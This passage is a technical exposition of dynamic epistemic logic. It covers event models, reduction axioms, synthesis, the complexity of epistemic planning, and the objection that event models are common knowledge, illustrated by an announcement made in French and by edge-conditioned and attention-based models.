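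These arrows can also keep Bob's beliefs consistent after the flat statement "It's heads." If the event e has a Q⁺ loop for Bob as well as its ordinary loop, the product gives him an arrow from (w,e) to itself, and he comes to believe p. Contracting on ¬p and then announcing p has the same effect. Belardinelli and Zhang leave the general properties of such two-step revision to future work.

The new arrows can remove too many of the hearer's beliefs. Let q mean that a second coin shows heads, and suppose Bob believes ¬p and q. Contracting on ¬p adds arrows to every world where the first coin shows heads, including those where the second shows tails, so Bob also stops believing q. The modeller can avoid this by contracting on ¬(p ∧ q), which adds arrows only to worlds where both coins show heads. But Belardinelli and Zhang prove that no single formula gives the right result in a similar case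 where an onlooker is unsure what the hearer believes about the second proposition, although a model with four events and suitable Q⁺ arrows does.

A more serious problem is that agents can become unsure of their own beliefs. Suppose the coin shows tails, and Bob has looked at it while Ann watched. His only arrows are a loop at v, where the coin shows tails, and a loop at w, where it shows heads. If someone now says, "It might be heads," he gains an arrow from v to w, but none from w to v, because at w he never believed the coin showed tails. At v he is now undecided about the coin, yet he considers it possible that he is sure of heads.

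Belardinelli and Zhang want their logic to allow for people who are wrong about their own beliefs, such as an employer who sincerely professes gender equality but consistently favours one gender in hiring. Plausibility models cannot represent such people. But a fully introspective agent should not stop being so just because someone tells her that she might be mistaken. The new update can make her lose full introspection even when both sets of arrows in the event model are equivalence relations, and it is an open question which event models always preserve it.

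## What event models can bring about

A single event designed for the purpose can bring about almost anything if it may change the facts. No ordinary informational event, however, can make Bob doubt a fact he already believed, so Belardinelli and Zhang had to add a second set of arrows to get that effect. Adding event operators to a language without common knowledge does not let it express anything new. No algorithm can decide, in general, which goals a planner can reach with a fixed set of events.

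### Rewriting a formula without its events

Five equivalences, called reduction axioms, move an event operator inwards past whatever follows it. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi state them for events that may have postconditions. For purely informational events, they take this form in the present notation:

| After the event comes | Reduction axiom |
|---|---|
| a basic statement | [E,e]p ↔ (pre(e) → p) |
| a negation | [E,e]¬φ ↔ (pre(e) → ¬[E,e]φ) |
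| a conjunction | [E,e](φ ∧ ψ) ↔ ([E,e]φ ∧ [E,e]ψ) |
| a belief | [E,e]B_a φ ↔ (pre(e) → B_a[E,f]φ for every f with e Q_a f) |
| another event | [E,e][F,f]φ ↔ [(E,e);(F,f)]φ |

In the last row, (E,e);(F,f) is the single event model that results from merging the two.

By the Action-Knowledge Axiom, which is the axiom for belief, if e can occur, Ann will believe φ after e exactly when, for each event f she would consider possible when e occurs, she already believes that φ will be true after f. This follows from how the product update defines arrows. Ann has an arrow from (w,e) to (u,f) when she had an arrow from w to u, she has one from e to f, and f can occur at u. So φ is true at all the pairs her arrows reach from (w,e) exactly when, for every f she has an arrow to from e, [E,f]φ is true at every u she had an arrow to from w.

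Take the whisper of p to Ann that Bob doesn't notice, with its events *message* and *skip*. The formula [E,*message*]B_a ¬B_b p means "after the whisper, Ann believes that Bob doesn't believe the coin shows heads". The axioms remove the event in four steps:

1. Ann's only arrow from *message* is a loop, so the formula is equivalent to p → B_a[E,*message*]¬B_b p.
2. By the axiom for negation, [E,*message*]¬B_b p is equivalent to p → ¬[E,*message*]B_b p.
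3. Bob's only arrow from *message* leads to *skip*, so [E,*message*]B_b p is equivalent to p → B_b[E,*skip*]p, and [E,*skip*]p is just p.
4. Putting the pieces together and simplifying gives p → B_a(p → ¬B_b p).

The result contains no reference to any event. It means that if the coin shows heads, Ann believes beforehand that if it shows heads, Bob doesn't believe that it does. This is true at both worlds of the opening model, but it would be false at w if Ann thought Bob might have peeked and seen heads.

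Showing that the rewriting always ends takes some care, because the right-hand side of an axiom can be longer than the left. When Ann looks under the cup, for example, Bob has arrows from each event to both events, so each time the operator passes a B_b, one formula becomes two. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi define a complexity measure c in which c([E,e]φ) = (4 + c(E)) · c(φ). Each step then leads to formulas of lower complexity, and 4 is the smallest whole number for which this works.

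Postconditions change only two parts of the method, the axiom for basic statements and the way two events merge. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi find it remarkable that so little needs to change.

### Why common knowledge blocks the rewriting

Let Cφ mean that φ is common knowledge, or common belief if the agents can be wrong. It amounts to an infinite list of formulas: B_a φ, B_b φ, B_a B_b φ and so on. The axioms can rewrite each formula on the list but not the whole list at once. After a public announcement of p, Cφ requires φ to be true at the end of every chain of arrows that stays among the worlds where p was true. Without events, the language can describe what is true at the end of every chain, but it can't restrict the chains to worlds where p is true.

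Baltag and colleagues prove that no other rewriting avoids this. One of their examples has six worlds in a circle, numbered 0 to 5, and one agent, whose only arrow from each world leads to the next. The statement p is false only at world 3, and q is true only at world 0. The formula "p can be announced, and afterwards some chain of arrows leads to a world where q is true" is true at world 4 and false at world 1. The announcement deletes world 3, so the arrows from world 1 stop at 2, while those from world 4 still lead through 5 to 0.

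An ordinary belief operator depends only on worlds one step away, and worlds 2 and 5 both satisfy p and not q. A common-knowledge operator covers the whole circle from either world 1 or world 4. A formula without events or nested operators therefore can't distinguish world 1 from world 4. Formulas with deeper nesting can, but each fails in the same way on a large enough circle, so no single formula works for every circle. When the arrows represent knowledge, the proof needs two agents, because common knowledge for a single agent is just that agent's knowledge.

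In place of an axiom, Baltag and colleagues use a rule of inference, the Action Rule. To prove that ψ is common knowledge after e, one finds a formula χ_f for each event f that a chain of arrows reaches from e, including e itself. These formulas must satisfy two conditions:

- χ_f implies [E,f]ψ.
- If f has an a-arrow to g, then χ_f ∧ pre(f) implies B_a χ_g.

The rule then lets one conclude that χ_e implies [E,e]Cψ. The second condition justifies each step from one link of a chain to the next. For the public announcement of a basic statement p, one can choose ⊤ as the only χ, because p is always true after its own announcement. The rule then gives [p!]Cp, which means that announcing p makes it common knowledge.

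Another remedy is to start with a richer language. Propositional dynamic logic can describe paths, such as "follow anyone's arrows any number of times, but only through worlds where p is true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that van Benthem, van Eijck and Kooi used an epistemic version of this logic to restore the reduction axioms. Event operators then again add no expressive power, because the language can already restrict paths in this way. The drawback is that the language also contains many complicated combinations of arrows for which they said they had found no practical use.

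### Private and public announcements compared

A language with common knowledge and private announcements can express something that a language with common knowledge and public announcements cannot. Baltag and colleagues prove this with a formula that is true when Ann can privately receive p and, after she does, some chain of her arrows leads to a world where Bob considers ¬p possible.

The proof compares two models that are almost the same. Stated for the coin and simplified to a single chain, the first has a starting world s, a tails world t and a row of heads worlds h₁, h₂, …, hₙ. The coin shows heads at s too. The arrows are:

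- for Ann, a loop at every world, an arrow from every heads world to t, one from t to h₁, and one from each h to the next;
- for Bob, a single arrow, from hₙ to t.

The second model has one more arrow, which takes Ann from s directly to h₁.

Suppose Ann receives the private message p at s. The message can't occur at t, so her arrow from s to t has no counterpart between the *message* pairs. In the first model, her only arrow from (s,*message*) is its loop, and Bob has no arrow from that pair, so the formula is false. In the second model, her arrows run from (s,*message*) along the row to (hₙ,*message*). Bob's arrow then leads to (t,*skip*), where the coin shows tails, so the formula is true.

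Public announcements can't separate the two models in this way. An announcement that deletes t also deletes the target of Bob's only arrow, so the difference disappears. If t stays, Ann's arrows already lead from s to h₁ through t in the first model, so the common-knowledge operators reach the same worlds in both. A formula could still distinguish the models by counting the steps along the row to Bob's arrow, but any given formula fails to do this if the row is long enough. An announcement that deletes part of the row only cuts hₙ off in both models.

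The private message succeeds because it removes Ann's path through the tails worlds while keeping those worlds in the model for Bob. But the models are unusual, since Bob has no arrows at most worlds and therefore believes everything there. The theorem covers all Kripke models, and this proof doesn't show whether it still holds if agents must have consistent beliefs.

The language with public announcements and the language with private announcements can each express something the other cannot, and a language with operators for all event models is strictly more expressive than both. Baltag and colleagues describe the private language as "more expressive", but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Bryan Renne showed in 2008 that the public language also contains a formula that the private one cannot express.

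### Events that leave the facts alone

After a purely informational event, every pair (u,f) has the same facts as u, and an agent has an arrow from one pair to another only if the old model has an arrow for that agent from the first pair's world to the second's. So every possibility an agent considers afterwards has the same facts as one the agent considered before.

Logicians call the new model a refinement of the old one. A refinement links worlds of the two models so that linked worlds agree on the facts and each arrow from a new world matches an arrow from the old world linked to it. The old model may have arrows that the new one lacks. In *A composable language for action models*, French, Hales and Tay (2014) state the result that every purely informational update produces a refinement.

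### Events that can change anything

Postconditions remove almost all of these limits. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi prove that for nearly every finite starting situation and every formula that is true in some model, there is an event after which that formula is true. Their construction has two parts:

1. Announce a formula that describes the actual world so fully that only this world, or exact duplicates of it, satisfies it. If everyone considered the actual world possible, what remains is in effect one world with a loop for each agent.
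2. Take a finite model in which the goal is true and turn it into an event model. Each of its worlds becomes an event with precondition ⊤ and the same arrows, and the postconditions set every basic statement to the value it had at that world.

Pairing the single remaining world with these events reproduces the target model. Both steps fit into one event model if every event has the full description as its precondition.

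Suppose the coin shows heads and nobody has looked. The goal is that the coin shows tails, Bob believes so, and Ann believes it shows heads. In the opening model, p alone singles out w, so two events are enough:

| Event | Precondition | The coin afterwards | Ann's arrow leads to | Bob's arrow leads to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *turned*, designated | p | tails | *left* | *turned* |
| *left* | p | heads | *left* | *left* |

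The product contains only (w,*turned*) and (w,*left*), and the goal is true at the first. This could represent a case where both players learn that the coin shows heads, and someone then turns it over where Bob can see it and Ann can't. The construction requires only a model of the desired result, so we don't have to find such a story to use it.

The precondition has to be weaker if someone has ruled out the actual world. Suppose the coin shows heads and Bob is convinced that it shows tails. With precondition p, he would lose his arrows, as he does after a public announcement. If both events have precondition ⊤, the product contains two copies of the target model, one from w and one from v. Bob's arrows lead into the copy from v, and the goal is still true. An event that sets the coin to heads can also make Bob believe heads, but he doesn't learn that he was wrong, since he can go on believing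 that it showed tails before.

Two conditions remain. For agents to end up with consistent beliefs, their beliefs must already be consistent throughout some part of the model that contains the actual world, because no product update restores lost arrows. The event may also change the truth values of only finitely many basic statements. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi call their result strong because it covers every specification one could write down, and weak because the present situation therefore places no constraint on the future. In applications, the interesting constraints come from limiting which kinds of event can happen.

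### Building an event from a goal

Event models without postconditions cannot achieve some goals. Logicians use the term synthesis for the task of finding an informational event that achieves a given goal, if one exists. In *To Be Announced*, van Ditmarsch (2020) distinguishes local synthesis, which starts from a goal and a particular situation, from global synthesis, which starts from the goal alone. The task in global synthesis is to find one event model that achieves the goal wherever any event model could.

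Global synthesis often needs several designated events. For example, if the goal is that Ann knows whether p, we can use the event model in which she looks under the cup, with both *heads* and *tails* designated. A public announcement of one fixed formula does not work, because someone would have to choose between announcing p and announcing ¬p before knowing which is true. James Hales proved that global synthesis always succeeds if we can use any event model with finitely many designated events.

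French and colleagues give the axioms behind this result. When the arrows needn't have any special properties, three principles do most of the work:

- An event can bring about a purely factual goal only if it is already true.
- Suppose the goal is that every world Ann considers possible satisfies one of γ₁, …, γₙ, and that she considers at least one world of each kind possible. An event can bring this about exactly when, for each γᵢ, she already considers possible some world where an event could bring about γᵢ.
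- Goals of this form for different agents don't interfere, so one can treat Ann's and Bob's separately.

Suppose we want an event after which Ann considers two kinds of world possible, one where the coin shows heads and Bob believes it (and has consistent beliefs), and one where it shows tails. By the second principle, she must already consider possible some tails world and some heads world where an event could make Bob believe heads. By the same principle applied to Bob, he must consider heads possible in that heads world. The opening model meets both conditions. The same steps yield the event model. Its designated event has precondition ⊤, and Ann's arrows from it lead to one event with precondition p and one with precondition ¬p. Bob's arrow from the p event leads to another event with precondition p. All remaining arrows can lead to *skip*.

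For knowledge, or for introspective belief, the goal needs more preparation because an agent's arrows from different worlds depend on one another. French and colleagues treat these cases too. In one of their examples, James, Ed and Tim have applied for a grant, and the goal is for Ed to learn that they got it. James should not learn the outcome, but should know that Ed or Tim knows it. Tim should not learn it either, but should know that if the application failed, James knows. Three messages are enough. Ed receives congratulations, James reads that at least one applicant on each grant has heard the outcome, and Tim reads that the first investigator on every unsuccessful grant has been notified.

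Because of principles like these, "some informational event can bring about φ" is always equivalent to a formula that mentions no events, and an algorithm can decide whether it is true in a finite model. By contrast, van Ditmarsch reports that adding an operator for "some public announcement brings about φ" makes the language more expressive and its set of satisfiable formulas undecidable. The problem is easier when private events are also allowed, because they can change each agent's beliefs separately, while an announcement affects everyone at once.

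### Different diagrams with the same effect

Synthesis yields one event model for a goal, but others may have the same effect. Two event models are equivalent if they can occur in the same situations and always lead to bisimilar results. Two Kripke models are bisimilar if one can link their worlds so that linked worlds agree on all facts, and every arrow from one linked world has a matching arrow from the other, with the two arrows leading to worlds that are also linked. The same formulas are true in bisimilar situations.

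One could compare event models in the same way, requiring equivalent preconditions instead of matching facts. Two event models that pass this test are equivalent, but some equivalent ones fail it. For example, the hidden camera's two possible photographs of the coin, both designated, always lead to results bisimilar to those of *skip*, but they fail the test because neither of their preconditions, p and ¬p, is equivalent to ⊤, the precondition of *skip*.

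Floor Sietsma and Jan van Eijck's notion of action emulation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia presents, lets several events together match one. An emulation links events e and f of two event models under these conditions:

- The preconditions of e and f can be true together.
- If e has an a-arrow to e′, then f has a-arrows to one or more events that are linked to e′ and jointly cover it. That is, where pre(e) and pre(f) are both true, agent a believes that if pre(e′) is true, so is the precondition of at least one of these events.
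- The same holds with the two models exchanged.

The designated events on each side must likewise cover those on the other. In the camera example, *skip* is linked to both photographs. The two photographs together match its loop, because p ∨ ¬p is true wherever ⊤ is. In the other direction, *skip* alone covers either photograph.

Emulation guarantees equivalence. In 2016 the encyclopedia listed the converse as an open question, but it holds when the events in both models are split finely enough that each precondition settles whether each relevant formula is true. Every event model is equivalent to one of this kind, so an algorithm can test whether two event models have the same effect.

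Splitting also simplifies postconditions. The light switch sets q to the truth value of ¬q. Van Ditmarsch and Kooi replace such an event with two that nobody can tell apart, one with precondition q that makes q false and one with precondition ¬q that makes q true. Every event model has an equivalent whose postconditions only set statements to true or to false. The equivalent model can be much larger, since an event that changes n statements may need 2ⁿ copies. A single public event that can only set q to true or to false can't act as a switch when people are unsure whether the light is on, because it leaves q with the same value everywhere.

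### Two events as one

The events of a merged model are pairs, and an agent has an arrow between two pairs when she has one in each component. If the second event g sets q to ψ, the merged event (f,g) sets q to [E,f]ψ, because g takes effect in the situation f produces. If g doesn't change q, the merged event keeps f's postcondition for q. For two flips of the switch, [E,f]¬q is equivalent to ¬¬q, so the merged event leaves q unchanged.

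The whisper to Ann and the later whisper to Bob combine into one event model with four events. Three have precondition p, and the fourth, in which nobody hears anything, has precondition ⊤. In the opening model, the first three can occur only at w and the fourth can occur at both worlds, which gives the five worlds that the two separate updates produced.

When preconditions are purely factual and there are no postconditions, the order of events doesn't affect the result. The first event can't affect whether the second can occur, so the merged precondition is pre(f) ∧ pre(g). Order can matter when preconditions mention beliefs. For example, Ann can say "I know it's heads" after looking, but not before.

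### Planning with a fixed stock of events

A planner usually can't invent new events, so synthesis doesn't generally solve planning, even though merging turns every plan into one event model. In *Complexity Results in Epistemic Planning*, Bolander, Jensen and Schwarzentruber define a planning task as a starting situation, a finite library of event models and a goal formula. A plan is a sequence of events from the library, with repetitions allowed. Each event must be applicable when its turn comes, and the goal must be true at the end.

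In one of their examples, the coin shows heads and nobody has looked. The library contains a whisper of p to Ann, a whisper of p to Bob and a public announcement of p. The goal is that both believe p but neither believes that the other does:

B_a p ∧ B_b p ∧ ¬B_a B_b p ∧ ¬B_b B_a p.

The two whispers form a plan in either order. The public announcement prevents the goal from being reached, because each player then believes that the other believes p.

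No algorithm can tell, for every planning task, whether a plan exists. Bolander reports in his 2017 survey that this is true even with only two agents, no common knowledge in the language and no postconditions. A search that tries all plans of length one, then all of length two, and so on, will find a plan if there is one. If there is none, the search may never end, because the models can keep growing and producing new situations. An algorithm can always check whether a given plan works, however, since model checking needs only a limited amount of memory.

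Planning becomes decidable if preconditions contain no belief operators. If the goal nests belief operators at most n deep, evaluating it requires following chains of at most n arrows from the actual world. Factual preconditions don't require looking any further, however many events come first, and with finitely many basic statements, only finitely many situations differ within n steps. A precondition such as B_b p requires looking one step further each time an event uses it, so a long plan may depend on arrows arbitrarily far away.

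Bolander's survey gives these results for deciding whether a plan exists:

| Preconditions | Postconditions | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| May mention beliefs | None needed | Undecidable |
| Facts only | Allowed | Decidable |
| Facts only | None | PSPACE-complete |
| Facts only, with public and private announcements | None | NP-complete |

The known upper bound in the second row is a tower of n + 1 exponentials for goals of depth n, so a decidable problem may still be infeasible to solve. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, as in the last row, but nobody knows a fast way to find one.

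Bolander and colleagues explain why planning is easier without postconditions. The order of events doesn't matter, so a plan is a choice of how often to use each event. For formulas of depth n, repeating an event stops making a difference after at most as many uses as there are distinct longest paths, cut off at n steps, from the designated event. One use each is enough for the two whispers and the announcement, which leaves eight combinations to check. The goal is true only after the two whispers without the announcement.

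Another approach keeps knowledge in the preconditions and restricts the models instead. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning* (2023) argues that planning becomes decidable if one adds the axiom K_a K_b φ → K_b K_a φ to the logic of knowledge. But the axiom excludes some familiar situations. Suppose only the second of the three children is muddy, and the father has just said that at least one of them is. Child 2 sees two clean foreheads, so she knows that she is muddy. Since she knows child 1 can see her forehead, she also knows that he knows she is muddy. But child 1 doesn't know that she knows, because he can't rule out that his own forehead is muddy too, in which case she wouldn't know about hers.

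## The objection that everyone knows the event model

The arrows between events don't depend on the world where an event occurs. If Bob can tell *heads* from *tails*, he can tell them apart everywhere in the Kripke model. Nalls and Bjorndahl (2017), in *Endogenizing Epistemic Actions*, argue that this makes the event model itself "effectively common knowledge" among the agents. Their argument has four steps:

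1. An event model has one set of arrows for each agent, and the product update uses the same set at every world.
2. No agent can therefore consider possible a world where Bob would notice more of an event, or less, than he does at the actual world. Who can tell which events apart is in effect common knowledge.
3. People are often unsure what others noticed. To represent this, the modeller has to split an event into several versions that differ in who notices what.
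4. Which versions the model needs depends on what the agents know about one another beforehand, so the modeller cannot design the event model without looking at the Kripke model.

The words "in effect" are needed because the language can express the consequences of Bob's being able to tell these events apart, but not the ability itself. The claim is also compatible with deception. When someone whispers to Ann and Bob notices nothing, he is wrong about which event occurred, but it is still true in every world that if there is a whisper, Ann hears it.

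The fourth step limits an advantage of event models. The same event model for Ann's look under the cup works whether or not Bob has already peeked, but what the players know about each other's eyesight, hearing or languages is harder to separate from the event.

### Carl speaks French

Anne and Bob are colleagues, and neither knows whether the board passed a policy this morning (p). Carl, who is honest and comes straight from the meeting, tells Bob the result while Anne watches from too far away to hear. This is a semi-private announcement with two events, *passed* (precondition p) and *failed* (precondition ¬p), which Bob can tell apart but Anne cannot. Afterwards K_a(K_b p ∨ K_b ¬p) is true, so Anne knows that Bob knows whether the policy passed. This is correct, since she saw Carl tell him.

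Now suppose Carl speaks loudly enough for both to hear, but in French, which Bob understands and Anne does not. Bob can again tell the two events apart and Anne cannot, so the event model and the result are the same, but this time the result is wrong. Anne may not know whether Bob understands French, in which case she shouldn't know that he has learned anything. In the model, Bob also knows that Anne is still ignorant, although he may not know that she doesn't understand French.

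Nalls and Bjorndahl first repair Anne's side. They add the basic statement q, "Bob understands French", which gives a Kripke model with four worlds. Anne cannot tell any of them apart. Bob knows whether q is true but not whether p is. This alone doesn't help, because an update with the two-event model still tells Bob the result at every world, including those where he understands no French. The event model therefore needs a third event:

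| Event | Precondition | What it represents |
|---|---|---|
| *passed, understood* | p ∧ q | Carl says the policy passed, and Bob understands |
| *failed, understood* | ¬p ∧ q | Carl says it failed, and Bob understands |
| *not understood* | ¬q | Carl says one or the other, and Bob doesn't understand |

Bob can tell all three events apart, and Anne can't distinguish any of them. Exactly one event can occur at each world, so the product has four worlds. Bob knows the result only at the two where he understands French. Anne's arrows lead to all four, so she doesn't know whether he knows the result.

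Next, change one detail of the story: Anne does understand French, but she still doesn't know whether Bob does. The Kripke model stays the same, since it contains no statement about Anne's French. In the event model, she must now be able to tell *passed, understood* from *failed, understood*. But *not understood* can occur whether the policy passed or failed, and Anne has a loop there. In the product, she therefore has arrows between a world where the policy passed and one where it failed, so she doesn't know the result even though she understood every word. Redrawing the arrows between the three events doesn't help as long as Anne has a loop at each. Nalls and Bjorndahl have to split the third event in two:

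| Event | Precondition | Anne's arrows lead to | Bob's arrows lead to |
|---|---|---|---|
| *passed, understood* | p ∧ q | both *passed* events | itself |
| *failed, understood* | ¬p ∧ q | both *failed* events | itself |
| *passed, not understood* | p ∧ ¬q | both *passed* events | both *not understood* events |
| *failed, not understood* | ¬p ∧ ¬q | both *failed* events | both *not understood* events |

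Anne now distinguishes the events by what Carl says. Bob distinguishes them by whether he understands Carl and, if he does, also by what Carl says.

If Bob is unsure about Anne's French as well, there are eight combinations of what Carl says, whether Bob understands and whether Anne does. The modeller can merge the two in which neither understands, which leaves seven events. For n listeners whose French is in doubt, the same method gives 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1 events. Even though Carl can say only two things, ten listeners give 2,047 events.

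### What the objection shows

One could reply that event models can represent the case, since the larger models give the right results. Nalls and Bjorndahl accept this. Baltag and colleagues had already allowed events to be split when what an agent can observe depends on the world, as with Bob's glasses.

Nalls and Bjorndahl reply that the events then no longer describe what happened. Carl made one announcement, and whether Bob understood it is a fact about Bob. Intuitively, *passed, understood* and *passed, not understood* are the same action with different audiences. One could answer that an event includes how it is received as well as what the speaker does, especially since event models don't represent who acts. Nalls and Bjorndahl would be willing to overlook their philosophical objection if the method worked well in practice.

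One part of the objection is harder to answer. The event model has to repeat Bob's knowledge of French and Anne's doubts about it, although the Kripke model already contains both. A small change to the story, such as letting Anne understand French, requires a new event model even when the Kripke model stays the same. The modeller has to work out the intended result first and then design events that produce it.

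The assumption that everyone knows the event model is harmless when everyone can see who is in a position to notice what, as when bystanders hear one side of a telephone call. *Group Knowledge of Hypothetical Values* (2025) adopts it deliberately. In its logic, one agent may gain access to another's database. The data can stay private, but who gains access to what is always common knowledge, so the events need no arrows.

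### Arrows that depend on the world

Nalls and Bjorndahl's own solution lets each agent's arrows between events vary from world to world. Let Q_a(u) be the set of a's arrows between events at world u. In the updated model, a has an arrow from (u,f) to (t,g) if and only if u R_a t and Q_a(u) contains an arrow from f to g. Worlds and facts work as in the ordinary product update.

Updating a model of knowledge yields another model of knowledge if each Q_a(u) is an equivalence relation and Q_a(u) = Q_a(v) whenever agent a cannot tell worlds u and v apart. The second condition means that agents always know which events they can distinguish. For example, Bob knows whether he understands French, even if Anne is unsure. The ordinary product update is the special case where Q_a(u) is the same for every world u.

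The French case now needs only the original events, *passed* and *failed*:

| World | Policy | Bob understands French | Anne's arrows between events | Bob's arrows between events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | passed | yes | all four | loops only |
| 2 | failed | yes | all four | loops only |
| 3 | passed | no | all four | all four |
| 4 | failed | no | all four | all four |

Each world permits one event, so there are again four worlds after the update. The arrows work out as follows:

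- Bob had arrows between worlds 1 and 2. To keep them, he would need arrows between *passed* and *failed* at those worlds, and he has none. So he learns the result.
- Bob also had arrows between worlds 3 and 4. There he does have arrows between *passed* and *failed*, so he keeps them and learns nothing.
- Anne had arrows between all four worlds and keeps them all.

The three-event model gave the same result. If Anne understands French, the modeller changes her column to "loops only" and gets the result of the four-event model. If her French is in doubt too, the Kripke model has eight worlds, but there are still only two events, and her arrows between them depend on whether she understands French at each world.

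The drawback of this method is that formulas about facts and knowledge cannot describe the new arrows, which belong to the Kripke model. Two situations may satisfy the same formulas of this kind and still differ in what Bob will know after Carl speaks, so the reduction axioms can't eliminate event operators from the language. Nalls and Bjorndahl restore the reduction by adding basic statements that mean "if e occurs, agent a cannot rule out that f is occurring". The enlarged language is strictly more expressive than the one they set out to axiomatize, and in 2017 they described this as unfinished work. Bjorndahl and Nalls (2021) is a longer version under the same title.

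Their update also copies each agent's arrows between events unchanged from the old world to the new one, so no event can make Bob more or less observant, for instance by distracting him. The events and their preconditions are the same at every world, so it remains common knowledge that Carl speaks the truth.

### Arrows that carry conditions

In Bolander's model of the father who wraps a present while his daughter may or may not be in the room, an arrow has a condition. *A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models (Extended Version)* (Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl, 2025) develops this idea into a general theory. In an edge-conditioned event model, every arrow from e to f has a source condition φ and a target condition ψ. The updated model then has an arrow from (u,e) to (t,f) if the agent had an arrow from u to t, φ is true at u and ψ is true at t.

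In the French case, Bob has an unconditional loop at each of the two events and arrows between them with source condition ¬q. Anne has all four arrows unconditionally. The result is the same as with world-dependent arrows, but one formula replaces Bob's column in the table. If a later event's postcondition changes q, Bob's arrows adjust automatically at the next announcement.

This approach, unlike Nalls and Bjorndahl's, keeps the reduction axioms without any new basic statements. In the axiom for belief, [E,e]B_a ψ is equivalent to "if pre(e), then for every a-arrow from e to an event f, with source condition χ and target condition χ′, χ → B_a(χ′ → [E,f]ψ)". If every source and target condition is ⊤, this is the Action-Knowledge Axiom.

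Belardinelli and colleagues also prove that every edge-conditioned model has an equivalent ordinary event model. Their construction splits each event into one version for every consistent combination of the conditions on its arrows and their negations, and adds that combination to the version's precondition. Splitting *passed* and *failed* on the condition ¬q gives four events with the same preconditions as Nalls and Bjorndahl's. So the reply to the objection is correct in general: ordinary event models can represent everything that edge-conditioned models can, though they may need more events.

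Kooi and Renne's generalised arrow updates, an earlier formalism, also put conditions at both ends of an arrow but have no preconditions on events. They are as expressive as event models but sometimes larger. Van Ditmarsch, van der Hoek and colleagues (2018) prove in *Arrow Update Synthesis* that one can also construct them from a goal.

### Listeners who may not be paying attention

The difference in size is greatest when any number of listeners may be distracted. Bolander and others introduced a logic for this in 2016, with a basic statement for each agent that says whether the agent is paying attention. *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents* (2023) refines it, so that an agent can attend to one fact and ignore another. The event models are ordinary ones, with statements about attention in the preconditions. Two rules determine the arrows when an event reveals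 p:

- An agent who attends to whether p considers possible only events that reveal p and in which she attends to it.
- An agent who doesn't attend to whether p considers possible only events that reveal nothing about p.

A distracted listener therefore differs from Anne in the first French story, who knows that Carl has said something but can't tell what. The distracted listener believes that nobody has said anything on the subject, much as Bob believes that *skip* has occurred when someone whispers to Ann.

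These models grow exponentially with the number of agents and with the number of facts announced. The edge-conditioned version needs only one event for each part of the message. In an example from Belardinelli and colleagues, someone reads a job application that describes both strong publications and contributions to diversity. One event reveals both facts, one reveals only the publications, one reveals only the contributions to diversity, and one reveals neither. The reader cares only about publications, so her arrow from the event that reveals both leads to the one that reveals only the publications. Afterwards she believes that the applicant has strong publications, but she has no opinion about the contributions to diversity.

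Belardinelli and colleagues prove that ordinary event models cannot avoid the growth. For an announcement of a single fact p to n agents, the edge-conditioned model has a size proportional to n, while every equivalent ordinary event model has at least 2ⁿ events. The proof runs as follows:

1. Choose any group of agents and suppose that exactly these are paying attention.
2. Take a Kripke model with two worlds. At the actual world p is true, and every agent's only arrow leads to the other world, where p is false.
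3. After the announcement, the attentive agents have lost this arrow, because they know that p was announced. The others still have an arrow to a world where p is false.
4. An ordinary event model can produce this difference only through the arrows that leave its designated event. Two different groups therefore need two different designated events.
5. There are 2ⁿ groups, so there are at least 2ⁿ events.

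With twenty agents, that is more than a million events. Nalls and Bjorndahl showed with examples that the number of events grows. The theorem shows that, at least for attention, better modelling could not have avoided this growth.

### Languages that generate event models

Another option is to keep ordinary event models but have a computer write them. Baral, Gelfond and colleagues (2012), in *An Action Language for Reasoning about Beliefs in Multi-Agent Domains*, complain that event models "hard-code the roles of agents". In their example, A is B's prisoner and wants to take a key so that his friend C sees it and B doesn't. A waits until C is there, distracts B, signals to C and then takes the key. The distraction and the signal change who will notice the next action, so with ordinary event models the modeller has to supply a different model of taking the key for each combination of people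 watching.

Their language describes what an action does separately from who notices it. Conditions such as "if C is watching A" determine whether an agent is fully aware of an action, aware that it happens but not of its outcome, or oblivious to it. The language covers less than event models do. Its longer presentation, *An Action Language for Multi-Agent Domains* (2015), leaves lies, misleading actions and actions with several possible outcomes to future work.

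Rajaratnam and Thielscher, in *Representing and Reasoning with Event Models for Epistemic Planning*, manage with a single kind of law, "a causes x if y", where x is either a change in the facts or an observation that belongs to one agent. The first French story, in which Anne understands nothing, takes two such laws:

- Carl's announcement causes Bob to observe "passed" if p ∧ q.
- Carl's announcement causes Bob to observe "failed" if ¬p ∧ q.

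The procedure generates the event model by going through every combination of truth values for the conditions. The two conditions can't both be true, so three cases remain: only the first is true, only the second is true, or neither is, which amounts to ¬q. Each case becomes an event with that precondition. An agent can tell two events apart exactly when they cause different observations for that agent. Bob observes "passed", "failed" or nothing, so he can tell all three events apart. Anne observes nothing in any of them, so she can't tell any of them apart. This is the three-event model that Nalls and Bjorndahl constructed by hand.

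If Anne understands French, the modeller adds two laws, by which she observes "passed" if p and "failed" if ¬p. The procedure then generates the four-event model with the right arrows. If her French is in doubt, the modeller adds to her laws the condition that she understands it, and the procedure generates a model with seven events. The modeller no longer has to work out the event model in advance, and if the story changes, only the laws about the person concerned have to change.

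Rajaratnam and Thielscher prove that their language can describe every event model whose arrows are equivalence relations. It can't describe secret messages or lies that someone believes, because those require other kinds of arrows. The laws save the modeller work but don't make the event model smaller. In their main example, three agents can open a box, peek at a coin inside, and signal to or distract one another. Eleven lines of laws describe these actions, but the event model has 45 events.

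The objection also applies to the most recent of these languages. *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language* (Burigana and Fabiano, 2026) defines a standard format for epistemic planning problems, which the 2026 International Planning Competition adopted for its epistemic track. The format attaches arrows to types of observer, such as "fully observant" and "oblivious", instead of to named agents. Each agent has a condition for each type and gets the arrows of the type whose condition is true, so one description of a private announcement can be used for any choice of recipients.

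But the update evaluates these conditions once for the whole situation, not separately at each world. Burigana and Fabiano prove that it always has the same effect as an ordinary event model with the same events. In the French case, suppose the modeller uses the events *passed* and *failed*, and makes Bob fully observant if q and unable to tell the events apart if ¬q. Since Bob understands French at the actual world, he becomes fully observant at every world, and Anne again knows that he has learned the result.

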